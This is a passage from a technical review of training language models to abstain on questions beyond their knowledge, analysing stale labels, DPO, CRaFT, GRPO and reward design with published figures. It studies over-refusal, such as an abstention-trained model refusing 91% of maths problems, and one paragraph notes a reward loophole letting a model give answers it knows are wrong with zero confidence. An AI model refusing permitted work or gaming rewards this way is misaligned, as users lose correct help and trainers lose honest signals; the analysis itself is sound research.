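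On ScienceQA, a set of science questions not used in training, the methods ranked similarly to the guided results. The truthful rate was 63.8% for ORPO, 62.6% for CPO, 60.1% for DPO, 59.5% for SFT and 56.1% for the original model. Two further tests are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues counted every refusal as a success on blurred photographs and on medical images, where CPO scored 93.9%, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. Medical questions also have correct answers, so these scores measure willingness to refuse rather than ability to recognise gaps in knowledge.

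Their check of the model's internal probabilities is weak evidence too. ORPO training raised the average log-probability per token of "I don't know" from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The abstention became more likely on both kinds of question, and the gap between them grew only from 0.08 to 0.13. Song and colleagues take this as proof that the model has internalised the boundaries of its knowledge. They also report perplexity, but that is the same measurement on another scale ($e^{0.63}$ is about 1.9, their perplexity for unknown questions).

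## What happens when the model changes and the labels do not?

A label records what the model could answer when it was sampled, but training then changes the model. In Cheng and colleagues' recipe, the labels describe the model before its SFT warm-up, so they are already one training stage old when DPO starts, and they stay fixed while DPO changes the model further.

### One question after more training

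Take the capital of Australia again. The original model mostly answered "Sydney", so the question counts as unknown and the stored pair prefers "I don't know" to "Sydney". Here are three ways in which the answers might change:

| Ten answers after some training | What is out of date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" ten times | the label | the pair trains the model to abstain on a question it can now answer |
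| "Melbourne" nine times, "Canberra" once | the rejected response | the pair pushes down an answer the model no longer gives |
| "I don't know" ten times | the method of measurement | new samples cannot show whether the model could answer |

Labels can also become outdated when the model becomes less reliable. If the model answered "Canberra" every time when the pair was built, but training has since made its answer unreliable, the stored pair still trains it not to abstain.

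Test scores have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues object that the truthful rate sorts test questions by the original model's answers. A trained model therefore gets credit for abstaining on a question it can now answer.

Cheng and colleagues' recipe filters out some stale labels as a side effect. A pair for a question labeled unknown needs a wrong answer from the warmed-up model, so any such question that yields a pair still fails the ten-out-of-ten test. If the model now gives the right answer, "Canberra", every time, there is no wrong answer to reject and the script builds no pair. Questions labeled known get no such check, because one right answer is enough to build a pair. A question that has slipped from ten right answers to three would still train the model not to abstain. With a threshold of 0.5, stale labels can survive in both directions, because one wrong answer doesn't show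 that a question is still unknown.

### How many labels go stale?

Zhu and colleagues call the mismatch between fixed labels and a changing model a "dynamic conflict". To measure it, they gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct a short trial fine-tuning, which they call rehearsal training:

1. Measure the model's correctness on every training question. As before, this is the probability of the right option on MMLU and sampled accuracy on TriviaQA.
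2. Fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. On MMLU, the right option needed a probability of at least 0.99. On TriviaQA, all ten answers had to be right and nearly identical in meaning.
3. Measure correctness again and subtract the first score from the second.

(The printed formula subtracts the original certainty instead of the original correctness. This must be a slip, because certainty on MMLU is never positive, so no question's score could ever fall.)

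Of 5,175 MMLU questions with correctness below 0.5, 3,571 improved, or 69%. On TriviaQA, the share was between 12% and 22.5% of 42,457 questions, depending on the size of the trial set. The published counts also show what happened to the questions that started at 0.5 or above:

| Question set | Trial examples | Share that rose, starting below 0.5 | Share that rose, starting at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
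| MMLU | 200 | 64.1% | 16.8% |
| MMLU | 500 | 62.8% | 23.2% |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 69.0% | 13.2% |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 68.6% | 9.5% |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 22.5% | 3.9% |

These shares overstate how many labels became wrong, because any rise counts. A question whose right option went from 5% to 6% is among the 3,571, although its label should stay the same. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many questions crossed the threshold.

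The MMLU figures also don't look like a general gain in knowledge. With 1,000 trial examples, the right option became more likely on only 34% of all 14,042 questions. Low scores mostly rose and high scores mostly did not, as they would if the trial had flattened the model's probabilities. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.80, with 0.05 for each of the others. Doubling the temperature raises the right option to 0.19 and lowers the wrong one to 0.54, so the score improves even though the wrong one is still the most likely.

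On TriviaQA, chance alone could produce the 12%. If a question's true accuracy stays at 0.3 and its first score was below 0.5, a second set of ten answers has a 47% chance of scoring higher than the first. At a true accuracy of 0.1 the chance is 34%, and at 0.01 it is 9%. A second set of ten answers from the untrained model would have measured this noise, but the study did not collect one. The rise to 22.5% with 8,000 trial examples is harder to attribute to chance, since resampling noise should be much the same at every trial size.

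Better formatting could explain part of that rise. The script required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that learned to write "Shakespeare" in the expected form would appear to have learned the fact.

The trial probably did not teach the model new facts, because it contained no answers to the questions on which the model improved. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as a poor way to add knowledge in general, since a model needs extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and the SFT stage is comparatively small. Any real improvement is therefore more likely to be better recall of something the model had already learned.

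Forgetting may be just as important. As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with their reference answers and no abstentions. Correct answers to the test questions fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. The model must have gone from right to wrong on at least 4.9% of the questions, though the two tests used different prompts. On MMLU, similar training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.5%.

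### CRaFT's filter

CRaFT uses the trial to decide which unknown questions to leave out. If the model's correctness on a question rises, the filter discards it, assuming real training would also make it easier to answer. CRaFT then selects from the remaining questions by certainty, as described earlier. Known questions stay in the data even if their scores fall, so the filter does not address forgetting.

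The published algorithm is stricter than this description, because it keeps an unknown question only if its score falls. If none of the first ten answers to a TriviaQA question are right, its score cannot fall, so the algorithm would discard the questions that most clearly show gaps in the model's knowledge. A figure caption gives the milder rule, which removes only questions whose scores improve. The difference hardly matters on MMLU, because a score is unlikely to stay exactly the same.

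On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave 63.9% correct answers and 21.6% wrong ones when trained with labels based on correctness alone. With CRaFT, wrong answers fell to 9.6%, but correct answers also fell, to 53.3%, and abstentions rose from 14.5% to 37.1%. This is an improvement if a wrong answer is at least 1.9 times as bad as an abstention. But Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, and it led to fewer correct answers than the simpler labels in seven of eight tests.

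Those comparisons test the filter and selection by certainty together. The next table shows the effect of the filter alone by comparing CRaFT with a version that only selects by certainty. Correct and wrong answers are given as percentages, and THS is the Truthful Helpfulness Score.

| Model and test | Correct, no filter | Correct, filter | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, filter | THS, no filter | THS, filter |
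|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, MMLU | 39.7 | 43.9 | 31.0 | 36.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7b, ARC-c | 51.4 | 54.7 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-7b, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 38.5 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-2-7b, NQ | 21.2 | 15.8 | 38.8 | 22.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 57.5 | 53.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-c | 75.8 | 74.1 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 21.4 |
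| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 49.1 | 43.5 | 18.0 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama3-8B, NQ | 22.3 | 19.0 | 41.6 | 27.5 | −5.8 | 0.4 |

The filter raised the score in six of eight tests, but in all six the model gave fewer correct answers. In the other two, it gave more correct answers but the score fell. Removing stale abstention labels should mainly have recovered lost correct answers, so the gains probably have another cause. Perhaps the unknown questions left after filtering are easier for the model to tell apart from known ones.

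Adding the filter to labels based on correctness, without selection by certainty, gave similarly mixed results. The score rose by 0.2 to 4.6 points in six of the eight tests, stayed at −0.1 in one, and fell from 12.2 to 6.5 for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on ARC-c.

The large gain on MMLU also depends on the size of the trial. The score was 27.2 without the filter, 27.7 with a trial of 200 examples, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. On ARC-c, only the 1,000-example trial gave a clear gain. The MMLU test has 1,540 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. Results for Llama-2-7b on TriviaQA were steadier, with scores between 23.2 and 23.9 at every trial size, about 2 points above the version without the filter.

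All of these models were trained with SFT, so any benefit for DPO is an inference. An SFT example with a stale label only makes the model more likely to abstain. A DPO pair also makes it less likely to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. That answer is still wrong after the model has learned "Canberra", so the rejected half of the pair remains useful.

### Training against old answers

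A stored pair can still have the right label after the model has stopped giving the wrong answer that the pair rejects. In the simplified policy with a separate score for each response, this would happen if the model switched from "Sydney" to "Melbourne". The table compares one update on the stored pair, which rejects "Sydney", with one on a new pair, which rejects "Melbourne", using the same exaggerated change of 0.5 in each score as before.

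| Response | Before | After rejecting "Sydney" | After rejecting "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 10% | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| "Melbourne" | 62% | 58.4% | 45.8% |
| "Canberra" | 27% | 25.4% | 32.9% |
| "Sydney" | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The stored pair still teaches abstention because the chosen sentence hasn't changed, but it takes less than 4 points from the mistake that the model now makes, compared with 16 for the new pair. Honesty pairs should therefore be less affected by old rejected answers than pairs that contrast two answers, where both responses can go out of date.

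Old or borrowed chosen responses cause a different problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that if a preferred response is very unlikely under the reference model, the weight on the pair shrinks towards zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. This can't happen on the first update, when every pair has the same weight. But suppose the probability of a chosen response rises from one in a trillion to one in a million while that of the rejected response stays the same. The margin is then about 14, and at $\beta=0.1$ the weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, even though the policy still almost never gives the chosen response.

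The basic recipe avoids most of this problem because the warm-up makes the model likely to produce the abstention sentence, and the correct answers come from the model itself. Pairs that use a reference answer as the chosen response, as in *Divide-Then-Align*, are more vulnerable to it.

Experiments on general chat data suggest that fresh responses from the model being trained help. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B with DPO on about 60,000 pairs. They kept the same prompts and ranking model but replaced stored responses from other models with Mistral's own. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, rose from 16.4% to 25.2%. Much of this gain came from longer responses, as the average length grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Corrected for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%.

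### Refusals that hide knowledge

Resampling the trained model seems the obvious way to update a label, but abstentions distort the result. If the model answers with probability $a$ and is right with probability $p$ when it does, its sampled accuracy is only

$$\text{acc}=a\cdot p.$$

Suppose the model would always say "Canberra" if it answered, but it abstains 70% of the time. Its sampled accuracy is 0.3, the same as for a model that always answers and is right three times in ten. With ten samples, the question almost never passes if all ten must be right, passes 15% of the time if at least five must be right, and passes 97% of the time if at least one must be right. Lax rules are therefore less sensitive to abstentions.

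Relabelling questions with the trained model can reinforce a wrong label. If a question is mislabelled unknown, the model learns to abstain on it, which lowers its sampled accuracy, and the next round of labelling marks the question unknown again. Labels based on agreement between samples can err in the opposite direction. Ten identical abstentions have an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, so a script that doesn't handle abstentions separately would treat them as a sign of certainty.

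The same problem affects the basic recipe after its warm-up. Correcting an over-refusal requires a pair in which a correct answer is preferred to an abstention, and the correct answer comes from a new sample. If the warmed-up model abstains on a question 98% of the time, ten new samples will all be abstentions in 82% of cases. The known questions that the model refuses most often are therefore the least likely to get a corrective pair. Saving the original model's correct answers for use in these pairs would solve this, even though those answers predate the warm-up.

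Some evidence suggests that abstention training can distort later measurements, though none of it tests relabelling directly. Wei and colleagues gave GSM8K mathematics problems to a model trained through SFT to abstain on factual questions it could not answer. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. A script that sampled the trained model would label nearly all of these problems unknown.

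Abstention does not explain all of the lost accuracy. Ordinary SFT on the same questions produced a model that never abstained but solved only 16.3% of the problems. A model trained on its own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5%. Training on answers without reasoning probably caused most of the loss.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models trained to refuse unsafe requests first and unknown questions second lost much of their general capability and gave fewer correct answers. The reverse order preserved both. The study suggests that training on unsafe requests first suppressed responses broadly, but a lower score alone can't show whether the models lost knowledge or only stopped expressing it.

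One workaround is to count only the samples that contain an answer. Collecting ten answers takes about 33 samples if the model answers 30% of the time, but about 500 if it answers 2% of the time. A prompt that forbids abstention would require fewer samples, but the forced answers may be less accurate than those the model gives when it is allowed to abstain.

Another way is to measure knowledge only before training. Becker and colleagues did this for the individual factual claims in 3,468 training responses. They wrote five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question from the base model. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions had an answer that supported it and no more than two had one that contradicted it. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 79.4% of the claims counted as known.

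The model declined 252 of 500 requests for a biography after training on responses with the unknown claims removed, compared with 4 after training on the original responses. Measuring the base model avoids such refusals, but training then changes the model, so the labels no longer describe it.

### Relabelling between rounds

In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a script or another model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. Shen and colleagues kept the total number of pairs constant and found that using more rounds with fewer pairs per round worked better, up to a point. However, the responses also grew longer from round to round.

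Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test on honesty pairs. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and then ran four more rounds, building new pairs each time. They labelled questions as known or unknown with the same 256-answer test as for SFT. For unknown questions, the preferred response was "I don't know" and the rejected one was a random wrong answer. For known questions, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, so nothing in the data directly discouraged over-refusal. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The shares of correct answers and abstentions after training are calculated from the published scores.

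| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| Round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
| Round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| Round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | −2.0 |

Three further rounds raised the score by almost 23 points, mostly in the third, when abstentions nearly tripled. In the fourth round, the score fell by about 15 points, with declines on all four question sets. Abstentions also fell, so the model was not drifting toward refusing every question. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the limits of repeated offline training.

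The loss itself may also cause such swings. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, as Shen and colleagues do, the exaggeration described earlier compounds. With a 60% majority and $\beta$ at 0.1, four rounds that each reached the optimum would multiply the odds of the favoured response by 11 million, so small errors in the labels could have large effects. This explanation is a guess, because Wei and colleagues do not specify their reference model for the later rounds.

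The experiment can't show how much fresh labels contributed. Wei and colleagues report that they built the new pairs "in the same way", so it is unclear whether they repeated the 256-sample test or only replaced the responses. The later models also had more training, and the study did not compare them with models given extra passes over the original pairs. Since CRaFT used SFT, neither study isolates the effect of stale labels on DPO.

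A second experiment by Wei and colleagues tested fixed labels in online training, where the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When they added the original labels, the rewards on questions labeled unknown changed to 1 for an abstention and −1 for any answer, even a correct one. The average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model changed.

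That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the results. Stale "unknown" labels should lead to more abstentions, but on CRAG, the factual questions the model had trained on, abstentions stayed at about 24% while wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. With a different reward, which counted abstaining on a known question as an error, adding the same fixed labels raised the average score from 4.5 to 11.7.

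Relabeling is also possible without an answer key. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models on mathematics and programming problems, treating the model's most common answer as correct. With this and feedback from a stronger model, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. None of their preference pairs involved abstention. On factual questions, each new round of relabeling could reinforce the mistakes a model makes consistently.

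### The cost of keeping up

The remedies differ in how much sampling they need and in what they correct:

| Remedy | Extra work | Stale labels | Old responses | Hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New responses after the warm-up | a few samples per question | drops some contradicted labels | replaced once | can leave over-refusals without a pair |
| Trial fine-tuning and filter | one short training run and a second measurement of every question | drops unknown questions expected to improve | unchanged | avoided, because the trial contains no abstentions |
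| Relabelling between rounds | sampling and checking in every round | corrected in both directions | replaced every round | distorts new labels unless the script allows for abstentions |
| Re-estimation at every update | sampling and checking throughout training | corrected continuously | none stored | still a problem if every sample is an abstention |

The trial run in CRaFT avoids hidden knowledge only because it differs from the real training, in which four out of five examples are abstentions, so it may poorly predict which questions the model will get better at answering. Sampling new responses after the warm-up is the remedy that takes the least compute, but it doesn't address changes that happen during DPO.

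Relabelling takes fewer answers if no round repeats a question. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO as resource-intensive because it repeats generation and annotation, but notes that each of $T$ rounds typically uses a separate $1/T$ of the prompts. Cheng and colleagues had about 78,900 training questions, so labelling them once with ten samples each takes 789,000 answers. Relabelling them all in each of four rounds would take almost 3.2 million. If each round instead labelled a new quarter of the questions just before training on them, the total would still be 789,000, and no label would be more than one round old. However, questions from the early rounds would never return, so the training would not correct anything the model later forgot about them.

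## How do offline pairs compare with rewards computed during training?

Online training is the most thorough way to keep up with a changing model because it stores no pairs. The current policy answers each question, a program scores the answers, and the next update trains on them. It is hard to tell whether this works better than stored pairs, because most comparisons change the reward as well as the source of the responses. The results also conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, PPO, an online method, had a slightly lower truthful rate than DPO.

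### One step with a group of answers

GRPO, the online method in most of the studies below, compares several answers to the same question with one another. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a response is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A penalty holds the policy near a reference model, and a cap on each change keeps one lucky group from moving the policy too far.

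TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses GRPO with the three-way reward mentioned earlier: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia's capital eight times early in training and eight times later on:

| Response | Reward | Early: copies | Early: advantage | Later: copies | Later: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
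| "Canberra" | 1 | 2 | +1.51 | 5 | +0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 2 | +0.30 | 2 | −0.71 |
| "Sydney" | −1 | 4 | −0.90 | 1 | −2.12 |

The mean reward is −0.25 in the early group and 0.5 in the later one. An abstention earns 0 in both, which is above the first mean and below the second, so the update encourages abstention early on and discourages it later. Nobody has to relabel the question as the model changes, because the program only compares answers with the reference answer, and whether "Canberra" is right doesn't depend on the model.

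A two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. An abstention therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. When Wei and colleagues trained with this reward, abstentions quickly fell to almost zero.

### Rewards for abstaining and rewards for a stated confidence

If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the expected three-way reward for answering is

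$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1,$$

compared with 0 for abstaining. Answering pays when $p$ is above 0.5. The reward therefore has a knowledge threshold built in, although no script ever labels a question.

In the early group, the basic recipe would label the question unknown and prefer "I don't know" to "Sydney", leaving the two correct answers unused. The reward ranks correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Stored pairs could include some of the same information if a script paired every sampled answer with an abstention and marked the answer as chosen only when it was right. The answer would then be chosen in a share $p$ of the pairs. By the optimum derived earlier, DPO would favour answering when $p$ exceeds 0.5, provided the reference model is equally likely to answer or abstain. But the stored pairs would still reflect the original value of $p$ after the model had changed.

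A different kind of reward asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure $c$ between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues give the formula for one such method, RLCR, by Damani and colleagues. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, it is

$$r=z-(c-z)^2.$$

The expected reward is $p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2$, which is highest at $c=p$. For a question the model gets right 30% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, 0.1 or 0.5 earns 0.05, and 0.9 earns −0.27. The three-way reward would teach the model to abstain both on this question and on one it gets right 5% of the time, so its responses would not distinguish between them.

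A preference pair can't teach the model to state 0.3 in this way, because it records which response was better but not by how much. Suppose the model can't tell which of its answers to this question are right, and a script compares two copies of the same answer, with confidences of 0.3 and 0. The copy with 0 is better whenever the answer is wrong, which is 70% of the time, so DPO would favour 0 even though 0.3 is accurate. The reward avoids this because the occasional loss from saying 0 about a right answer is much larger than the frequent loss from saying 0.3 about a wrong one.

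The exact formula matters here too. Wei and colleagues also list the rewards of two related methods, SaySelf, with $r=1-2(z-c)^2$, and RewardingDoubt, with $r=z\log c+(1-z)\log(1-c)$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. Both rewards are highest on average when $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. But under either formula, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns as much as a right answer with a confidence of 1, so a model could earn the maximum reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence in them. RLCR gives that wrong answer a reward of 0 and the right one a reward of 1. SaySelf and RewardingDoubt may prevent the problem by means other than these formulas.

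Wei and colleagues object that a model trained with any of these three rewards always answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. The objection is fair when the user sees only the answer. A user who also sees the model's confidence figure can ignore answers below a cut-off they choose, whereas TruthRL fixes the cut-off at 0.5 during training. Online training also does not calibrate a model by itself. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, GRPO lowered the calibration error even less than DPO did.

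### The same loss with fresher responses

The best evidence on freshness comes from an experiment that did not involve abstention. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied $s$, the number of updates between each copying of the latest weights to the model that generated the responses. Offline training copies the weights once, before training starts, and fully online training copies them after every update ($s=1$).

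For mathematics problems, a checker compared answers with the reference, and each pair had one right solution and one wrong one. For chat requests, a reward model ranked the responses, and each pair had the best and the worst. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
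|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Periodically sampling new responses during training closed nearly all of the gap between offline and online DPO. Sampling every 100 updates closed 91% of the gap on NuminaMath and gave a slightly higher score than online DPO on MATH-500, where the standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points. Sampling every ten updates closed 95% of the gap on AlpacaEval. GRPO did no better than online DPO overall, so in this experiment the age of the responses mattered much more than the choice between pairs and group rewards.

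Two further tests support this. Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial change when they paired every right solution in a group with every wrong one instead of picking one pair at random. Adding the GRPO loss to that version also made no difference.

However, the runs differed in the reference model as well as the interval. It stayed fixed in some runs and moved along with the generating model in others, which loosens the pull towards the starting point. The chat experiment also used only 1,000 requests for up to 1,500 updates. Since 32 updates cover all the requests once, a full run goes through them about 47 times, and an offline model would train on the same stored responses each time. Cheng and colleagues went through their pairs once, so fresh responses might have helped them less.

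Cheng and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both added a likelihood term to DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this term did not help when they resampled the responses. They attribute this to the chosen responses not losing much probability in their experiments, so there was little for the term to correct.

### PPO, DPO and the score for saying nothing

Studies that do involve abstention change more than one thing at a time. UALIGN, by Xue and colleagues, trains two small add-ons to the model, one to predict sampled accuracy from the question and the other to predict semantic entropy. A reward model uses the question, the answer and both estimates to judge whether the answer is right. The policy also receives both estimates in its prompt, and PPO trains it to earn a high score from the reward model. Their "PPO" baseline leaves out the estimates but is otherwise the same.

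The table gives their truthfulness score, the share of questions that the model either knew and answered correctly or did not know and declined. The averages cover TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open. The models did not train on LSQA, a set of questions about particular countries and cultures.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, LSQA | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
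| Two examples in the prompt, no training | 40.32 | 52.98 | 38.43 | 47.71 |
| DPO | 39.11 | 48.88 | 37.06 | 43.77 |
| PPO | 41.72 | 48.43 | 39.45 | 49.67 |
| UALIGN without predicted accuracy | 41.01 | 52.06 | 38.83 | 47.06 |
| UALIGN | 43.71 | 55.88 | 41.79 | 52.89 |

For Llama-3-8B, UALIGN scored 4.6 points higher than DPO. PPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO, and the estimates in UALIGN added the other 2.0. UALIGN's advantage over PPO depends on predicted accuracy, because without that estimate it scored lower than plain PPO on both averages. Online sampling does not explain the advantage, since both methods use it.

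The other 2.6 points can't be attributed to online sampling alone, because PPO also had a reward model. The DPO baseline may not have tested honesty pairs. Xue and colleagues state that the rejected responses were the model's own wrong answers, but not whether the chosen responses included refusals. If the chosen responses were all correct answers, the pairs didn't teach the model to abstain. Either way, no pair discouraged over-refusal, because a refusal was never the rejected response. PPO's lead over DPO also came mostly from NQ-Open, where PPO scored 24.19 and DPO scored 19.18, and it disappeared on LSQA for the Llama model.

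A model that always abstained would average at least 43.2% on Xue and colleagues' truthfulness score, which is higher than DPO and PPO and only half a point below UALIGN. The score can't be lower than the share of known questions multiplied by the model's accuracy on them, which they report separately. Dividing the score by that accuracy for each Llama model therefore gives an upper limit on the share of known questions. The lowest limits are 72.1% for TriviaQA, 60.5% for SciQ and 37.9% for NQ-Open, and a model that always abstained would be scored as truthful on the rest.

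### Offline, refreshed and online training in TruthRL

Wei and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The next table compares the first model and the best of the DPO rounds shown above with their online models, again averaged over four question sets. The abstention rate is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
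|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, best round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| GRPO, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

The two GRPO models differ only in their reward, but their scores differ by 21 points. With the two-way reward, online training scored 8 points lower than the best round of iterative DPO. General reinforcement learning from human feedback (−6.6) and RLKF, which uses feedback about the model's knowledge (1.6), also scored lower than that round, so sampling from the current policy isn't enough on its own for a high score.

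The three-way reward's 13-point gain over the best round of DPO came entirely from abstentions replacing wrong answers; the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wei and colleagues credit online training with this gain, but the two methods also used very different thresholds for abstaining. Their DPO pairs taught abstention only on questions that the original model got wrong in all 256 attempts, while the three-way reward favours abstention whenever accuracy is below 50%. A model trained with that reward should abstain more often even if both methods used responses from equally recent versions of the model. A DPO run with a 50% threshold would have made a fairer comparison.

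In tests without documents, TruthRL's three-way reward reduced the Llama model's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. That gives TruthRL a Truthful Helpfulness Score of about 18.6, compared with −0.4 for SFT on the 256-sample labels. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthRL scores 13.8 and SFT scores 5.6.

Unlike SFT, TruthRL also did not spread abstention to mathematics. The Llama model abstained on 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The written reasoning in its training responses probably helped, as it had with SFT.

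### A new estimate from every group

TruthRL never labels a question. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, kept the label but made the model produce a new one at every step. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied confident errors.) Their method has the model write its reasoning, then a short judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, and then a final answer or "I don't know". For each question, the current policy generates 16 such responses. If at least one final answer is right, the question counts as within the model's knowledge for that step, and otherwise as beyond it. The abstention reward is:

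| Group of 16 | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | 0 | 1 |

This reward has a weight of 4 in the total, compared with 8 for a correct final answer and 2 for a correct judgement of the reasoning. The remaining rewards are for proper format.

REIN's test is the earlier any-correct rule, recomputed with the current model. It is just as lenient, since one right answer in a group of 16 makes a wrong answer earn more reward than an honest abstention.

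It also has the problem of refusals that hide knowledge, because abstentions take up places in the group that answers could have filled. The size of this effect follows from the published weights, assuming that the accuracy reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and that every response gets the same format and reasoning rewards. When a model almost always answers, so that a group has one abstention and 15 answers, the abstention has a positive advantage on average only if the model's accuracy is below about 9%. When a model almost always abstains, so that a group has only one answer, that answer gets a large positive advantage if it is right and an equally large negative one if it is wrong. Answering therefore has a positive advantage on average only if accuracy is above 50%. Between 9% and 50%, training reinforces whichever habit the model already has. The three-way reward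 in TruthRL avoids this because its break-even point is 50% no matter how often the model abstains.

Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K and tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (the science questions called ARC-c above). They retrained R-Tuning and TruthRL for the comparison. The next table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over all four test sets.

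| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat models | 70.8% | 29.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 64.8% | 24.2% | 11.1% |
| TruthRL | 67.9% | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| REIN without the abstention reward | 72.6% | 27.4% | 0% |
| REIN | 71.7% | 18.8% | 9.5% |

Adding the abstention reward reduced wrong answers by almost 9 percentage points and correct answers by about 1, a far better trade-off than SFT usually achieves. A controlled comparison on GSM8K with the Qwen model gave a similar result. Plain GRPO answered 84.6% of the problems correctly and about 15% incorrectly. GRPO with the abstention reward, but without the judgement of the reasoning, answered 84.3% correctly and about 9% incorrectly. None of the methods in the study used preference pairs, so we can't tell from it how REIN compares with DPO.

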